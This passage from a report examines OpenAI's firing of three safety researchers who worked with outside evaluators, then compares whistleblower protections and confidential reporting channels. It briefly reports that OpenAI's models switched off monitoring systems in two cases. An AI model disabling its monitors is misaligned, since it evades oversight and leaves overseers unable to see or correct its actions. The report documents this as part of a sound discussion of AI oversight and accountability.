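Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

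Wang had signed a letter in July calling for slower AI development. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The three researchers credit her with coining the word "pacing" for the idea.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the chats were set to delete messages after a fixed time. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous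 meetings and fired them.

Each of them describes a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he replied in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

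### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked it to explain how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi.

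OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It agreed that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models and promised to announce agreements with assessors soon. But it stood by the dismissals, which it said followed "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

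### What remains in dispute

Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included working with METR, or that he wrote to Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI says she did wrong.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers shared any confidential information. All three say they never shared any outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, but that could be true even if someone at OpenAI had told him something they shouldn't have. The disappearing messages could have settled this, but without them neither side can prove its account.

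Nobody outside the dispute knows what the information was. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, which could be separate from the model designs. The three say OpenAI has never told them in writing what they allegedly mishandled.

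Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The researchers had criticised it openly for months without losing their jobs, and Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say he disliked much of what it did. Altman had endorsed the idea of pacing. If OpenAI had dismissed people just for signing the July letter, it would probably have dismissed many more. Employers also have legal reasons not to publish details of an employee's misconduct.

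That does not explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the employees themselves. Both reasons it gave Korbak and Balesni were about contact with safety organisations, and it broadened its public explanation after they objected. The company has since disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems, so the researchers' concern was serious, but these cases are not evidence of why it fired them.

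Balesni has suggested a third possibility, which part of him hopes is true, that the investigation was just badly run by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer. A company searching for a leak will naturally start with the staff who talk to outsiders most, and at OpenAI these included the people it had asked to work with evaluators. OpenAI could have dismissed them without meaning to punish safety advocacy, but their colleagues might still have concluded that such work put their jobs at risk.

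Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is plausible, but it is second-hand, and Korbak has an interest in the dispute. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

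The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by the start of December. In early September, Casar had already called OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack insufficient because the company had not released the agents' logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

The signatories belonged to the minority party, so they could only request information. Their party takes control of the House in January. Its committee chairs will then be able to subpoena the investigators' findings and the policies the researchers supposedly broke, which together would settle much of the dispute.

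### Warnings inside the company

The House letter also describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to Casar.

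Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished these two employees. Their case is more like that of the Tepco engineers who calculated the height of a possible tsunami and saw their managers postpone a decision. A law against retaliation would not have changed the executives' answer. An outside body could have acted on the warning, but the employees gave it only to the people responsible for the schedule.

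In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies this. The timing alone can't show which account is true, because an executive who objects to a launch may also have treated a colleague badly. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to prove such a firing was retaliation, and that other employees draw their own conclusions from it.

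All these accounts come from cases that ended badly, so they can't show how OpenAI usually treats people who raise concerns, or that it treats them worse than its rivals do. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned before warning publicly in September that AI could wipe out humanity. He had called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack a "holy s—" moment, which suggests that publishing safety findings can prompt employees to speak out.

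### When the outsider is an invited evaluator

A Tepco inspector who writes to a nuclear regulator knows that he has gone outside the company. It was less clear whether Korbak had done so, because OpenAI had invited METR in and asked him to help METR. Nothing in his account suggests that he thought of himself as a whistleblower.

Greenblatt also had several roles. He worked for Redwood while reading OpenAI's confidential records on METR's behalf and campaigning for a rule about how all companies should design their models. Korbak could presumably discuss the records with him but not the designs. The two subjects overlap, because how much investigators can learn from an agent's written reasoning depends on how the model was built. An honest researcher could therefore discuss design details without noticing, and a careless or disloyal one could claim not to have noticed.

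OpenAI could presumably read what its staff wrote on its own chat system, and it had not approved Signal. An employee therefore had no approved way to tell the investigators privately that a manager was limiting their work.

Charlie Bullock, who with Arnold had identified the gap in California's whistleblower law, withheld judgment on the dismissals in a post that Nolan quotes. He knew of no law that protects employees who share information with a private safety group, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. Any organisation can call itself a safety group, including one funded by a competitor or a foreign government. But METR had entered OpenAI under an agreement that let the company redact METR's report. Congress or a state could protect staff who speak to evaluators bound by such agreements, without protecting disclosures to everyone else.

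The agreements OpenAI announced in November resolve some of the uncertainty by restricting which employees can speak to Apollo and what happens if others approach it. Balesni had anticipated this difficulty. He recalled, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he asked colleagues why, given Altman's public promise of employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

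### The case for secrecy

AI developers have secrets worth protecting, and some of the people trying to get them are more dangerous than a safety researcher. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. Prosecutors must still prove the charge, and the case has no known connection to the three researchers.

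If a competitor learns how a model works, it can copy years of research in months. A hostile government could do the same and leave out the safeguards. Pachocki gave another reason for secrecy in his response to The Information's article. He was worried about setting off a race among developers to build models that nobody can monitor. A company that has found a powerful but dangerous technique may benefit the world by keeping it secret, but this also hides that the company is using it.

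An evaluator's secrecy also helps some employees raise concerns, because an evaluator that leaks commercial secrets will soon lose its access, and staff who wanted to confide in it will lose the chance. Anthropic, too, keeps details of model architecture from the evaluator METR.

However, OpenAI's security had been weak for years. NDTV reports that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many projects. Many people could therefore have leaked Astra's design, so contact with Greenblatt is a poor reason to suspect any particular person. Employees began complaining to executives and the board about lax security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with rivals. In August 2026, two years after Aschenbrenner had warned of much the same danger, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers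 to security work. The company says it invests heavily in protecting its technology and that its recent actions show that these efforts are working.

The need for secrecy justifies rules about who may discuss a model's design and on which device. It is a weaker reason for leaving those rules vague, because staff who don't know what they are allowed to say may avoid evaluators altogether or tell them too much.

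### What the law protects

California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a researcher dismissed after raising a concern needs a law that prohibits firing people for doing so. The table compares the main laws and the bill before Congress.

| Law | Who is protected | For what concern | Reporting to whom | With what remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Employees in any industry | A broken law | Government, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem | Lawsuit for damages |
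| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company's own channel, a public authority or, in some cases, the public | National courts; the employer must show that it acted for other reasons |
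| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the company | Complaint to the Labor Department, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53's greatest weakness is that it protects so few people. If a contractor testing a model for a developer finds that it helps users make a pathogen, SB 53 doesn't protect her, because she isn't an employee. An engineer who trains the model and sees the same result may not be protected either, because assessing risks isn't his job. Advocates for whistleblowers have criticised the law's narrow coverage, and earlier versions of the bill included contractors and advisers.

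However, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law. The general statute should protect any employee who reports this to the state. The employees left without protection are mainly those outside the safety teams who see a grave danger that no law or published promise forbids.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. The executive dismissed in January would probably not have met it, since harm to children from a product is unlikely to take that form. The two employees who complained about monitoring would have had a better chance. If an employee qualifies, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer, much as the law for nuclear workers does.

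Korbak and Balesni could try to claim protection under SB 53 for what they told their managers, even if the law does not cover their contact with METR. They worked on safety, and the law protects reports made inside the company. They would still have to show that a proposal about future model designs described a specific and substantial danger, which a court might doubt.

The European directive protects more people and lets them go public in some circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act within the time allowed or the danger is imminent. But its remedies depend on national courts in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but a European court probably couldn't reinstate her if she were fired for it.

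Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It covers contractors and former employees, and it protects people who report dangers to public safety even when those dangers break no law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to broaden the current proposals. The current text would help most of the people described here, but it would not protect someone who confides only in an evaluator.

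A separate federal law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity doesn't cover an employee who gives the same secret to METR, or one who discloses it to report a danger that is legal.

### Keeping the name from the employer

Legal remedies take years, so employees have more reason to keep their employer from finding out who reported. How well the recipient of a report can protect the employee's identity depends on its rules and on how it checks the report's claims.

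SB 53 requires large developers to let their safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must give whoever files a report a monthly update, and must tell its directors about such reports every quarter. These rules would have brought the warnings about monitoring to the board and left a record that it received them. But the company runs the channel, and the details in a report can still reveal who wrote it if few people knew the facts.

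California exempts safety staff's reports to the attorney general and developers' incident reports from its public records law. The attorney general's office still has to question the developer, and its questions may reveal who made the report. That risk is lower than usual at present, because in October 2026 the office subpoenaed OpenAI in a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and a question prompted by an employee's report would not stand out among the many others.

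The EU's AI Office takes reports through an encrypted website with an inbox that lets officials ask anonymous sources further questions. If officials learn who a source is, the EU whistleblower directive forbids them to reveal the person's identity without consent, unless the law requires it for an investigation or a court case. Even then, they must normally warn the source before disclosing it. Japan's nuclear officials had no comparable procedure when they sent Tepco their informant's papers. The AI Office can also hide its reason for asking a question by sending the same request for information to every large developer.

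The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and must usually keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but it deals only with breaches of securities law. Members of Congress can make a concern public faster than any agency, but they have no general legal duty to keep a whistleblower's name secret, and they gain more from publicity than a regulator does.

Employees who raise concerns with embedded evaluators have the least legal protection. METR or Apollo can make promises to a source, but their evaluators work in the developer's offices, and the developer can end the arrangement. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Evaluators could reduce this fear by interviewing everyone on a team separately and asking each person the same questions. A manager would then know that everyone had spoken to the evaluator, but not who had mentioned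 a failed test.

Messages that stay on an employee's phone can be exposed even if the recipient is discreet. OpenAI was looking for chats with one person, and nobody has said what else its investigators saw when the researchers unlocked their phones. An employee can refuse to unlock a personal phone, but refusing during a leak investigation would look suspicious, and she might lose her job. Anyone at OpenAI who now wants to write to the attorney general or the AI Office has good reason to use a device the company won't ask to see.
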